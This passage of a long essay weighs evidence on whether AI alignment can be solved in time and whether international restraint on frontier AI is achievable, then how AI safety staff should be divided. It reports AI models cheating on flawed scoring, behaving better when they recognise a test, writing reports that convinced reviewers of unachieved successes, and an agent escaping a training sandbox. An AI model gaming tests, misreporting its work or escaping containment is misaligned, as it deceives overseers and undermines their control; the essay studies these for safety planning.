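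peralice then took one environment in which Fable 5.2 did cheat and added a line saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Its cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. The same line had hardly any effect on the previous model, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work, which took a couple of days, very tentative. The added line may also have worked partly as a hint that cheating was unwelcome. Even so, a low cheating rate in an obvious test says little about what Fable 5.2 does elsewhere. On an ordinary programming task with a flawed scoring system, it still cheated.

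Anthropic used interpretability tools to look for the same problem, checking whether the model treated a situation as a test and let that affect a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that this happened in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed or in which direction.

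That estimate affects how much a good test result should raise confidence that a model is well aligned. Suppose a well-aligned model behaves well in 95% of tests, and a badly aligned one does so in 95% of the tests it recognises and 30% of those it doesn't. If a badly aligned model would never recognise a test, one good result raises the probability that the model is well aligned from 50% to 76%. If it would recognise 43% of tests, the probability rises only to 62%, and if it would recognise all of them, the probability stays at 50%.

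Tests for misalignment have already misled people. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind recalls that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% on Anthropic's tests. The model had become much better at noticing tests, so the score did not show that Anthropic had solved the problem. Monitoring models in use can partly substitute for testing, but UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

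### The step beyond human level

Even a perfect test could examine only models that already exist. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI who now leads research at Resolution, a new non-profit, expects a "phase shift" when models go from human level to superintelligence. In an 80,000 Hours podcast recorded in June 2026, he said that "none of the data you have is on that distribution". The leading companies plan to train good character into their models, have models help with supervision, and monitor them closely. Irving thinks this could work, but he knows of no strong argument that it will.

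His distrust comes partly from experience. Around 2022 he worked at DeepMind on Sparrow, a model that answered factual questions and had learned fairly well to avoid racist statements. The team then trained it to write poetry. It still answered questions without racism but readily wrote racist poems, so its good behaviour had not carried over to the new kind of task.

The Sparrow team could see the failure and correct it, but a failure in a superintelligent system may allow no second attempt. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith (2025) calls situations in which an AI could go rogue and succeed "dangerous inputs". Good behaviour matters most in these situations, but nobody can safely use them as tests, because failing one could be the catastrophe itself. Developers have to observe the model in safe situations and then find some reason to believe that its behaviour will carry over. Anthropic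 accepts part of this worry. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one limitation that a model's capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

Adding more safety methods may help less than it seems to, because the methods may fail together. The essay *Returning to ARC* discusses monitoring, control, and training that gives a model no incentive to seize power. Even people who are optimistic about these methods usually expect them to break down once humans can't recognise malicious behaviour even when it is pointed out to them. The essay argues that the methods would probably break down together, perhaps before AI is broadly superhuman. For example, if three methods each have a 20% chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is 0.8% if their failures are independent, but 20% if they always fail together.

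Irving says Amodei already held the opposing view in 2018 or 2019, when the two of them discussed their disagreement. On that view, if developers train a model on plenty of good behaviour and scale it up, the good behaviour generalises. Irving accepts that better models probably generalise better, but he thinks people rely on this too much. He also suspects that the companies end up with the people who trust generalisation. If so, a survey of their staff would find optimism whether or not it was justified.

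More data from today's models may widen the disagreement between optimists and doubters. Suppose an optimist thinks these models have a 90% chance of behaving well if alignment can be solved in time and a 30% chance if it can't. A doubter puts the figures at 90% and 80%. Both start out thinking there is a 50% chance that alignment can be solved in time. After three independent good results, the optimist is at 96% and the doubter at 59%, though both applied Bayes' rule correctly.

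Models are passing human ability at different times in different tasks, which is one reason to doubt a single phase shift. Anthropic reports that its 5.2 models solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Yet the earlier Mythos 5 made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on when METR (2026) gave it an open-ended research task. If this unevenness continues, researchers will have many small steps to study. That would help less if the abilities that matter for escaping human control, such as long-term planning, arrived late and close together.

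Irving thinks the step might work. He compares a misaligned AI to Lyndon Johnson, who as majority leader of the US Senate could decide when to call a vote, and waited until enough opponents had left the chamber. A rival of equal skill could have exposed the trick, and the Senate could have changed the rule. Irving hopes that AIs of equal ability can keep each other honest under better-designed rules.

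Each side's view implies a prediction that could fail. Hubinger and Jan Leike, another Anthropic researcher, both co-wrote *Teaching Claude Why*. In it, Kutasov and colleagues write that aligning superintelligent models is still an unsolved problem, but they are encouraged to think that more training of the same kind will work on future Claude models. That prediction would be wrong if misbehaviour in unfamiliar situations became more common with each generation despite the training. By May 2026 Anthropic had applied the methods to every production model since Opus 4.5, and the AISI incident involved a later model. That incident counts against the prediction, but a single hacking test without safeguards doesn't show a trend.

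Hubinger's worry is harder to disprove because it is about later models and allows for good behaviour from current ones. Writing as evhub in November 2025, he said that if he had to choose between what Claude 3 Opus would want on ideal reflection and what a median human would want, he would probably choose Claude. More good behaviour from similar models is therefore weak evidence against his worry. Good behaviour in work that supervisors can no longer judge would be stronger evidence, provided that researchers could check it independently.

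Researchers can imitate that situation on a small scale. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which the company had weak models supervise the training of stronger ones. Irving objects that experiments with current models approach superintelligence only from below. Resolution therefore plans to add mathematical models and scaled-down experiments that reproduce the problems expected above human level. This work could show that a whole family of methods faces a fundamental obstacle, which would be a strong reason not to rely on those methods.

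### If AI does the research

Years without a breakthrough lower the probability that a problem is solvable, but they are a weaker guide to future progress if AI is about to raise the success rate, λ. Suppose λ has been 0.05 per year for ten years and the initial probability that alignment is solvable was 50%. Ten years of failure lower that probability to 38%. If two years remain and λ stays the same, the chance of solving alignment in that time is under 4%. If AI raises λ to 0.5, the chance is 24%. Both estimates use the same 38% because past failures are evidence about whether a solution exists, but not about how fast automated researchers will search for it.

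Faster research also makes each further year without a breakthrough stronger evidence against success. At the higher rate, two such years would be as much evidence as twenty at the old rate, and would lower the 38% to 18%. People who defend staying in alignment research because AI will speed it up should therefore expect to give up sooner if no breakthrough comes.

AI speeds up capabilities research too, as METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests. The chance of solving alignment in time depends more on how the two speed-ups compare than on the size of either one. Suppose λ and the deadline hazard are both 0.2, so that a field that never gives up has a 50% chance of solving a solvable problem before the technology arrives. If AI doubles both, the chance is still 50%, though the solution or the technology arrives sooner. If AI doubles the hazard but multiplies λ by only 1.3, the chance falls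 to 39%.

The best evidence so far that automated research benefits alignment comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten known failures, such as deception and sycophancy, one at a time. For each failure, it searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained a model for about half an hour on a single chip, and used the benchmark scores to improve the method. The best methods greatly reduced all ten failures, and they also worked on a benchmark held back from the search, in longer audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

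Chen and colleagues gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours each to devise methods for the same benchmarks, and the best automated methods beat theirs. Starting the AI off with the humans' ideas didn't improve its results. The experiment shows that automated research can already speed up one part of alignment, but not that AI would beat a human team that had a year instead of eight hours.

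Chen and colleagues chose that part because success in it is easy to measure. They contrast it with problems such as supervising a model that knows more than its supervisors, where no benchmark can show whether a method works. Capabilities research has the same limit. METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with verifiable answers, but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development. If alignment research depends more than capabilities research on judgement that nobody can check, automation will help capabilities research more.

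The slow part of a project soon limits how fast the whole project can go. If half the work towards a solution is easy to check, and AI does that half ten times as fast while the rest goes at the old speed, the whole project goes only 1.8 times as fast. With 90% of the work easy to check, it would go 5.3 times as fast. People who agree about what AI can do may still disagree about how soon it will solve alignment, because they disagree about how much of alignment a benchmark can measure.

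Automation also makes reports of success less trustworthy. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AIs whose write-ups convinced reviewers of successes the AIs hadn't achieved. This occasionally happened even when the reviewer had instructions to look for that kind of cheating. Suppose automated researchers announce a solution to a hard-to-check problem in 90% of cases where they have one and in 45% where they don't. If we initially believe there is a 50% chance that they have solved it, an announcement raises that to only 67%. In the simple bandit model, a breakthrough raised the belief to 100%.

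### Which observations would tell the most

The table ranks some possible observations by how much their probabilities differ between the two hypotheses. Most of the figures are rough judgements made up for illustration. Readers who disagree can substitute their own, which will probably change the ranking less than the numbers. The figure for automated research assumes a λ of 0.5.

| Observation | Chance if alignment is solvable in time | Chance if it isn't | A 50% belief becomes |
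|---|---|---|---|
| The same training methods keep working over several generations of models, including on tasks where the models outperform their supervisors | 50% | 10% | 83% |
| Theory and experiments show that a main family of methods breaks down above some level of ability | 10% | 40% | 20% |
| Several companies find serious misbehaviour that their models had hidden during tests | 15% | 45% | 25% |
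| Two years of largely automated alignment research produce no breakthrough | 37% | 100% | 27% |
| Automated researchers solve a hard-to-check problem, and independent experts confirm it | 40% | 15% | 73% |
| Models behave well in tests that they demonstrably don't recognise | 80% | 55% | 59% |
| Models cause more accidents like those of 2026 | 80% | 95% | 46% |
| Misbehaviour in well-known test scenarios falls to zero | 90% | 80% | 53% |
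| Automated researchers fix more failures that public benchmarks measure | 95% | 85% | 53% |

The results that companies can produce most easily are the weakest evidence of whether alignment can be solved in time. They are still useful, because a model that fails a well-known test needs fixing, but even a long series of them shouldn't persuade anyone to stay in alignment research or leave it.

The observation at the top may come too late to use because it requires models that outperform their supervisors, and Irving thinks full superintelligence could follow such models within two or three years. Mathematics or small experiments could show, while there is still time to change course, that a family of methods breaks down. At a 50% belief, the chance of such a demonstration is only 25%, but a field can pay people to look for one now.

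<!-- For the editor: OpenAI's "Research acceleration: The jagged frontier" and Jaffe and Sherburn's "TasteVal" are left out because the researcher did not reach either page. There was no separate statement by Jan Leike to draw on, and the excerpt of Hubinger's essay stops before his reasons, so what would count against each view is inferred. Lindsey's remark on poor generalisation comes from the background summary, because the page's excerpt stops just before it. -->

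## What evidence shows whether restraint can be achieved?

Restraint may be even harder to achieve than alignment, so pessimism about alignment is not in itself a reason to work on restraint. The chance of achieving restraint is also uncertain, and estimating it requires separate evidence.

An international halt, the most demanding kind of restraint, requires five steps. Governments must want a halt, write a rule that covers the dangerous work, and have a way to check who is obeying it. Other states that could build the technology must comply, and the halt must last long enough for people to use the time. If each step has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have succeeded, the chance of completing all five is about 3%. If each has an 80% chance, the total rises to about 33%.

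Judging every step by today's politics can make the estimated chance of a halt far too low. Suppose there is a 20% chance that governments come to want a halt badly, and that each of the other four steps has an 80% chance if they do and no chance otherwise. A halt then has about an 8% chance. But each of those four steps has only a 16% chance overall, and multiplying all five figures as if they were independent would give about 0.01%. Carlsmith similarly thinks that people who dismiss restraint rely too much on the present political climate and forget how far it may change as AI starts to transform the world.

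Less ambitious restraint needs fewer steps. A company can slow down by itself, and a country can license its own developers without a treaty.

### Political will

Several powerful people and institutions moved towards some kind of restraint in 2026. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the UN Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for the most capable AI, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). Later that month, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding. The White House had also taken steps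 towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

In November, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theoretical journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that leading models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster, could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

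Publishing an essay, signing a voluntary accord and opening a hotline are weak signs of political will, because a government can easily do all three with no intention of slowing down. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms of the accord as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and leaving the companies to police themselves. A government letting foreign inspectors into its data centres would be much better evidence.

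Companies have accepted some competitive disadvantage for the sake of safety. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* linked the speed of its work to its safeguards, after a serious incident and early signs that its next model might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. In September an OpenAI agent escaped from a training sandbox, and the company says it then paused training and testing of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost". This shows that a leading company can stop temporarily despite competition, but not that it would stay stopped while its rivals caught up, and nobody outside the company could have forced it to.

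Political will could also grow quickly. Carlsmith cites Yudkowsky and Soares's example of the Second World War, in which the Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million people and spent about six trillion dollars in today's money. An effort of that size might well be enough to restrain AI. But the Allies were responding to invasions already under way, whereas the clearest proof of danger from AI may arrive too late for a response.

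### Reporting rules and limits

A transparency rule makes a company tell others what it is doing. This differs from restraint, because a company could obey the rule and still train an extremely dangerous model. The two are easy to confuse because the same bills and speeches often deal with both.

American laws on frontier AI (the most capable models) are almost entirely about transparency. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), by the trade publication The Paypers, describes New York's law alongside those of California and Illinois. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits. In Europe, a July amendment postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) in The National Law Review. The only American bill in the table that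 would impose a halt is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September.

| Measure | Position in December 2026 | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January | Companies publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report incidents within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Developers with annual revenue over $500 million publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours |
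| Illinois, SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Similar duties, with annual independent audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Safeguards for AI in sensitive uses |
| White House accord | Signed, but voluntary | Internal controls, audits and board oversight |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Not passed | A ban on superintelligent AI and a pause in advanced development |

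No law in force halts frontier development. The state laws show that legislatures can regulate powerful AI companies, but not that a legislature could make them stop. A company has far less reason to fight a reporting duty than a halt, and Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has long argued for requirements to assess risks.

Transparency can still make later restraint more likely. Incident reports give legislators evidence of danger, and people who carry out yearly audits will learn how to inspect an AI company. Without the audits, a government that suddenly wanted a halt would struggle to find qualified inspectors.

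The European delay is weaker evidence against restraint than it may seem, because the postponed duties mostly concern how organisations use AI in areas such as recruitment and hardly affect the training of frontier models. But it shows that a legislature can pass a rule and then postpone it, which is a bad sign for any halt that has to last for years.

The American bill shows how hard it is to write a workable rule. It would outlaw superintelligence and also systems with certain "precursor" traits. The magazine Reason objected in November that this would criminalise today's AI. Casar has since called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. A narrow rule is easier to defend but leaves developers more ways round it.

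Carlsmith describes how law could impose restraint within one country. Before taking a potentially dangerous step, a company would have to convince a neutral body that the step was safe, much as makers of aircraft and nuclear plants do. He is fairly optimistic about this kind of law compared with a treaty, because governments already know how to forbid research and punish people who continue it.

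### A limit on capability

At the end of November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin explains that the limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, but a company would first have to show it had enough safeguards for the next level. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing.

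OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as a measure, which describes how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model's uncertainty about the next piece of text is the same as if there were ten equally likely options, so a lower figure is better. Under a rule based on perplexity, companies would agree on a minimum figure and not train any model below it until they had reached some milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

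Anthropic's chief science officer replied in early December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but wrote that this measure has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It covers only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and not the reinforcement learning that follows, which teaches the model to do things like write code and solve scientific problems. A company that had reached the limit could therefore keep making its models more capable.

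Perplexity has an advantage over the more obvious measure, the amount of computing power used in training. A METR staff member quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. Perplexity captures that gain, which a limit on computing power misses. However, perplexity is harder for outsiders to check. They can find a large data centre from the air, but they can learn a secret model's perplexity only if its owner cooperates.

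The exchange is progress on the second step, because two rivals published figures that companies usually keep private and argued about the details of a rule. They have not gone much further. OpenAI doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to a company that didn't.

The companies do not want a halt either. Amodei proposes a law that would include speed limits to prevent AI from taking over all of its own development, but he calls stopping or pausing AI "infeasible and undesirable". He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that the race is dangerous but asks why the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. He notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic's commercial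 interest is a good reason to let someone else set the limits, but not to reject limits.

### Would other countries comply?

People often see the race to build AI as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced. On this view, an agreement not to race collapses unless somebody enforces it.

Carlsmith uses an example with two countries to show that the race could be easier to stop than this. If your country builds superintelligence and the other doesn't, there is a 50% chance of extinction, and otherwise your country leads the world. If the other country builds it first, the chance is 60%, and otherwise that country leads. If neither rushes, the chance falls to 10%, and otherwise the outcome is better than the other country leading but worse than yours leading.

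He gives no values for these worlds, so suppose a world led by your country is worth 1, one led by your rival is worth 0.5, and extinction is worth 0. Suppose also that if both countries rush, each is equally likely to finish first. Your average payoffs are then as follows.

| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 0.675 | 0.20 |
| You rush | 0.50 | 0.35 |

If your rival rushes, you do better by rushing too, because 0.35 is more than 0.20. But if your rival holds back, you do better by holding back, because a 90% chance of a shared future worth 0.75 is better than a 50% chance of leading the world. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone, so each wants to hunt the stag as long as the other does.

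Restraint therefore depends on trust. With these payoffs, your country should hold back if it is at least 46% sure that its rival will too. Carlsmith warns that when a government announces that its rival will never cooperate, the prediction can fulfil itself by making cooperation less likely.

The result depends on two judgements about the payoffs. If a government thinks a world led by its rival is worth less than about a ninth as much as a world it leads itself, its best choice is to rush whatever the rival does, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. The same happens if holding back still leaves a risk of extinction of a third or more. Both countries would therefore have a reason to break a pause in which nobody made progress on safety.

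The game can also favor restraint more than a stag hunt does. If both countries rush and either system can independently cause extinction, the risk is 80% and a country's payoff from joining the race drops to 0.15. Holding back is then the better choice even if the rival rushes.

All of this assumes that both governments believe the danger is real. A government that sees almost no risk has no reason to accept even a mutual slowdown, so a negotiator would first have to change its mind. The *Qiushi* essay matters more than an ordinary diplomatic statement because, if China's leaders believe it, they have a reason to hold back that doesn't depend on American pressure. The essay alone doesn't prove that they do believe it.

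### Checking compliance, and for how long

Inside a friendly country, checking depends mostly on access. Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside each leading company, as banking supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators without waiting for its rivals. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power, which would give evaluators specific measures to check.

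Checking a rival country's compliance is harder. Carlsmith thinks computing power is the best thing to monitor, because frontier AI needs large data centres full of specialised chips, and only a few companies, such as ASML and TSMC, can supply the chips and the equipment to make them. If an agreement broke down, the other side could threaten to attack the centres. He suggests that countries might build approved centres in vulnerable places to make that threat credible.

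Better algorithms weaken this kind of control over time. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14. The table shows how long a secret project would need to match a leader that had stopped.

| Time for required computing power to halve | Project with 10% of the leader's computing power | Project with 1% |
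|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 1.4 years | 2.8 years |
| 8 months | 2.2 years | 4.4 years |
| 14 months | 3.9 years | 7.8 years |

A halt would probably slow progress on algorithms, because researchers need computing power for experiments, but AI that does research could speed it up. Governments would find it much harder to detect a small team working on algorithms than a data centre. The Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme for years after signing a treaty against such weapons.

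International inspection can also expose technical secrets. A company can show its secrets to a regulator in its own country and expect them to stay there. But if the United States had to prove to an international body that its next model was safe, it would expect China to learn how the model worked, which would help any secret Chinese project. Countries can avoid this by halting all development and approving no new models, but then they have no orderly way to end the halt.

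Carlsmith concludes that a large coalition could be reasonably confident of preventing the most dangerous AI for at least a few years, but he doubts that it could do so for decades. His judgement concerns a system that nobody has built, but it suggests that a long halt would be harder than a short one for technical as well as political reasons.

### Two plans

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants a long pause. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) begin with an "Off Switch", the laws, institutions and technical means that would let countries stop dangerous AI work when they chose to. They expect this to lead to a "Halt", a worldwide moratorium that would last until researchers had good reason to think they could continue safely, which might take decades.

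This future is compared with three others. In one, the US government races to build advanced AI and control it worldwide. In another, governments continue to leave companies mostly alone. In the third, countries slow each other's progress by threatening sabotage.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
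| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-touch regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are Barnett and Scher's judgement of how dangerous each future would be if it came about, not how likely it is. The table therefore gives a reason to want a halt, but does not show that one is likely. Barnett and Scher also concede that a halt would be difficult to bring about, would delay the benefits of AI and is not a complete strategy.

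Their distinction between the switch and its use is still helpful. A government that doubts the danger can agree to build the switch, because it might want to stop terrorists from using AI. Agreeing to build it therefore takes less political will than agreeing to stop. The July statement by AI company employees rests on the same idea.

The AI Futures Project also wants an international agreement but would let development continue. In July 2026 it proposed a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China that would delay superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* reports. Several companies in several countries would continue development slowly and openly. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the proposal's six authors, wants outsiders to be able to check the companies' safety work, so he would have the companies reveal everything except their models' weights (the numbers a model learns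 in training).

Such openness would make leaks by inspectors less of a problem, because there would be fewer secrets to leak. But it would also require the leading country to give up most of its lead, and would give better algorithms to anyone running a hidden project. The slowdown would have to last about fourteen years, far longer than the few years that Carlsmith thinks countries could rely on. MIRI's plan may need even longer. Supporters of either plan have to show that verification will improve greatly or that a shorter delay would be worthwhile.

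Kokotajlo told Axios that it is good to recommend what would help, even to an audience that probably won't listen. He doesn't claim that governments are about to agree. His reasoning is sensible for a think tank publishing a plan, but less helpful to someone choosing a career, who needs to know whether her work would make the audience more likely to listen.

### How restraint could do harm

Restraint could also make things worse. Carlsmith, who supports serious efforts towards restraint, is most worried that it would concentrate power. A national regulator can forbid an unsafe model without owning one, just as an aviation authority can regulate aircraft without building them. But there is no neutral authority between countries, so restraint may lead them to merge their AI projects or let the strongest country impose its will. Searching the world for secret research on algorithms could also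 require frightening levels of surveillance.

An unrestrained race may concentrate power too, in whichever company or country wins, and a slower pace would give people time to prepare. A treaty could also divide oversight among several bodies and expire unless its members renewed it. These arguments are convincing for a few years of limits on large data centres, but much less convincing for a ban that must stop every small team for decades.

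A country that slows down alone may also lose its lead to less careful developers elsewhere. Amodei cites the danger of authoritarian states building AI first as one reason not to pause, and he wants to keep export controls on chips while seeking cooperation with China on safety. In the two-country example, a country that drops out while its rival continues raises the risk of extinction only from 55% to 60%. It mostly loses the chance to lead the world. That loss is serious if the rival is a dictatorship, but objecting to it is different from claiming that slowing down makes extinction much more likely.

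A campaign that asks for too much, or a rule that restricts harmless products, can also cause a backlash against AI safety without making anyone safer. Supporters of restraint can lower this risk by asking for the means to stop AI development before they ask for it to stop, and by tying limits to measurable criteria. Some risk will remain, because an industry that expects to lose money will resist even a well-written rule.

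In 2023, Nora Belrose made the objection to a pause that bears most directly on technical research. She argued that researchers align AI by trying methods, seeing what goes wrong and correcting it, and that a pause would confine them to models no stronger than GPT-4, which she thought was already fairly well aligned. She said this would bring back the conditions before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when researchers had no general system to study and produced theories that, in her view, had aged badly.

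In 2023 Amodei also saw little sense in a slowdown, but he now calls today's models an almost endless gold mine of insight. If a pause began now, researchers would still have models that cheat, deceive and break out of test environments, which is the behaviour they need to study. Belrose's argument against a pause would regain its force if the worst problems appeared only in stronger models, as Geoffrey Irving expects. Even then, it would support letting researchers build such models slowly under close supervision, but not companies racing to build them.

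Belrose also warned of an "overhang". If a pause stops companies from training better models but chips keep improving, the companies can make a sudden leap when it ends. She estimated that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 2.5 years, which would multiply it by 16 in a decade but by only about 1.7 during a two-year pause. Better algorithms are the larger problem over two years, because at the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, they would cut the computing power needed for a given model to an eighth. If research on algorithms continued during a pause, the pause would have to end gradually, with a new safety check at each level of capability.

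<!-- For the editor: none of the researcher's pages documents SB 53, the RAISE Act, SB 315, the EU postponement, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act or the Qiushi essay. Because the plan for this section asks for them, they come from the background summary and are named in plain words without markers; the primary documents still need checking. The page with Belrose's argument is marked as background only, so she is named, as the plan asks, but the page is not. -->

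## How much of the AI safety field should move now?

A field with more than a thousand people can do both technical research and governance work, so it has to decide how many people to put into each. If each extra person in either kind of work reduces risk by less than the one before, the field does best by moving people to wherever the next person would help more, until the next person would help equally in both. It can therefore be right to move some people while most stay where they are.

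How many should move depends on how quickly the returns fall. In comparing AI safety with a smaller cause, Dickens tentatively assumes that the value of extra money is inversely proportional to the amount already being spent. If the same is true of people, the next person adds half as much in a field that is twice as large. The best division is then:

*people in research ÷ people in governance = value of doubling research ÷ value of doubling governance work*

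A count of AI safety organisations in September 2025 found the equivalent of 620 full-time people in technical research and 489 in governance and other non-technical work. The table applies the rule to those numbers.

| Value of doubling research, compared with doubling governance work | Best number in research | Change from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Three times as much | 832 | 212 move into research |
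| 1.27 times as much | 620 | Nobody moves |
| The same | 555 | 65 move to governance |
| Half as much | 370 | 250 move to governance |
| A quarter as much | 222 | 398 move to governance |

Someone who thinks doubling governance work would do twice as much good as doubling research should still want 60% of the researchers to stay in research.

The answer also depends on how one groups people. Only about 79 of the 489 worked at organisations classed as advocacy groups. If technical research, policy research and advocacy were equally valuable, each should have 370 people. Advocacy would then need almost 300 more, which is over four times the shift of 65 people needed when policy research and advocacy count as one category.

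### People and money

The 2025 count contains errors in both directions. It covered only organisations known for AI safety, so it missed many academics and Chinese groups. It put Anthropic's technical safety staff at 40 and OpenAI's at 15, which look like underestimates. But it counted 25 people at a Cambridge research centre where, according to someone who works there, perhaps a quarter of the work is relevant.

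A better count is hard to make because some people appear at several organisations and some charities spend only a fraction of their budgets on AI. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research* (2026) describes both problems in one person's notes from several weeks of mapping the field for MATS, a training programme for researchers. MATS had not published the resulting figures when the notes appeared.

The notes also describe Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington advocacy group with 34 employees, which the 2025 count left out. Adding it would raise the number of advocates by more than 40%. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, used LinkedIn profiles to estimate that in the United States alone, 202.5 full-time equivalents worked on governance research in 2025 and 55.75 on advocacy.

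Money has grown faster than headcount. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. The forecasts of 2026 giving in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) add up to about $1.8 billion across all the funders listed, though this total counts some money twice.

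Neither source divides the total between technical research, policy research and advocacy. Dickens's figure of under a tenth for getting policies adopted is based on quick estimates, and he says he didn't seriously try to measure the amounts. A former employee of the Center for AI Policy guessed that direct advocacy received about 2.5% of the field's money in 2025, or $20 million, but thought the share could be anywhere from 1% to 15%. Americans for Responsible Innovation alone probably now spends more than $20 million a year, though some of that pays for research. The dollar figure is therefore probably out of date, but the 2.5% share may still hold because spending on everything else has grown too.

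These numbers support the claim that advocacy is small compared with technical research, but they are too rough to show whether it should be two or five times its present size.

### What the field's leaders wanted

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting, surveyed attendees ahead of the event. They published the answers of the 59 who agreed to share them. Respondents could choose up to three of 14 areas of work as "most important to direct significantly more resources to". Advocacy came first, followed by policy and governance. Technical safety research came tenth, chosen by 15% of the 58 people who answered the question.

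*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* cites the survey as evidence that the field should put more into advocacy. The survey is good evidence that many well-informed people hold that view, but weaker evidence that researchers should leave their jobs. The question was about additional resources, which could come from new money in a year when funding more than doubled. A respondent could consider technical research the field's most valuable work and still not choose it because it already had enough resources. If everyone had chosen three areas at random, about 21% would have chosen each one, so the 15% who chose technical research indicates a mild lack of enthusiasm.

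The sample is also narrow. One critic estimated that the invitees represented about 30% of thinking on the subject. The critic also noted that the reading list included popular memos arguing for some of the priorities that then did well. The organisers replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos.

On a separate question about whether to put more or less into preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, respondents leaned slightly towards less on average. But those who expected AI to be able to do most jobs by 2032 leaned towards more, while those who expected it later leaned clearly towards less. The survey therefore gives little support to the idea that short timelines make people lose interest in misalignment, though people with short timelines may still prefer to address it through policy.

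### Arguments for moving

Geoffrey Irving told podcast host Reed that many safety researchers at AI companies should leave for governments or non-profits. He argued that the companies already employ many such people, so one more contributes less there than elsewhere, though he added that it would probably be bad if they all left at once. He thinks researchers resist this conclusion because each believes nobody else would pursue her project. He suggested that they see themselves instead as people who know a lot about AI safety and could advise a government on many aspects of it, while the company found others to do some of their old work.

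Irving has worked at two AI companies and a government institute, so he is well placed to compare them, but the public figures don't clearly support him. In the 2025 count, the UK's AI Security Institute had 75 people, more than the safety team of any single company. Its American counterpart had only 10, so the case for moving may be much stronger in some countries than in others. Irving also says that governments sometimes listen only to other governments. When he was at the UK institute, it could present independent groups' findings to foreign officials who would have paid less attention to the groups themselves. If he is right, a researcher may achieve more in government even where the team is already large.

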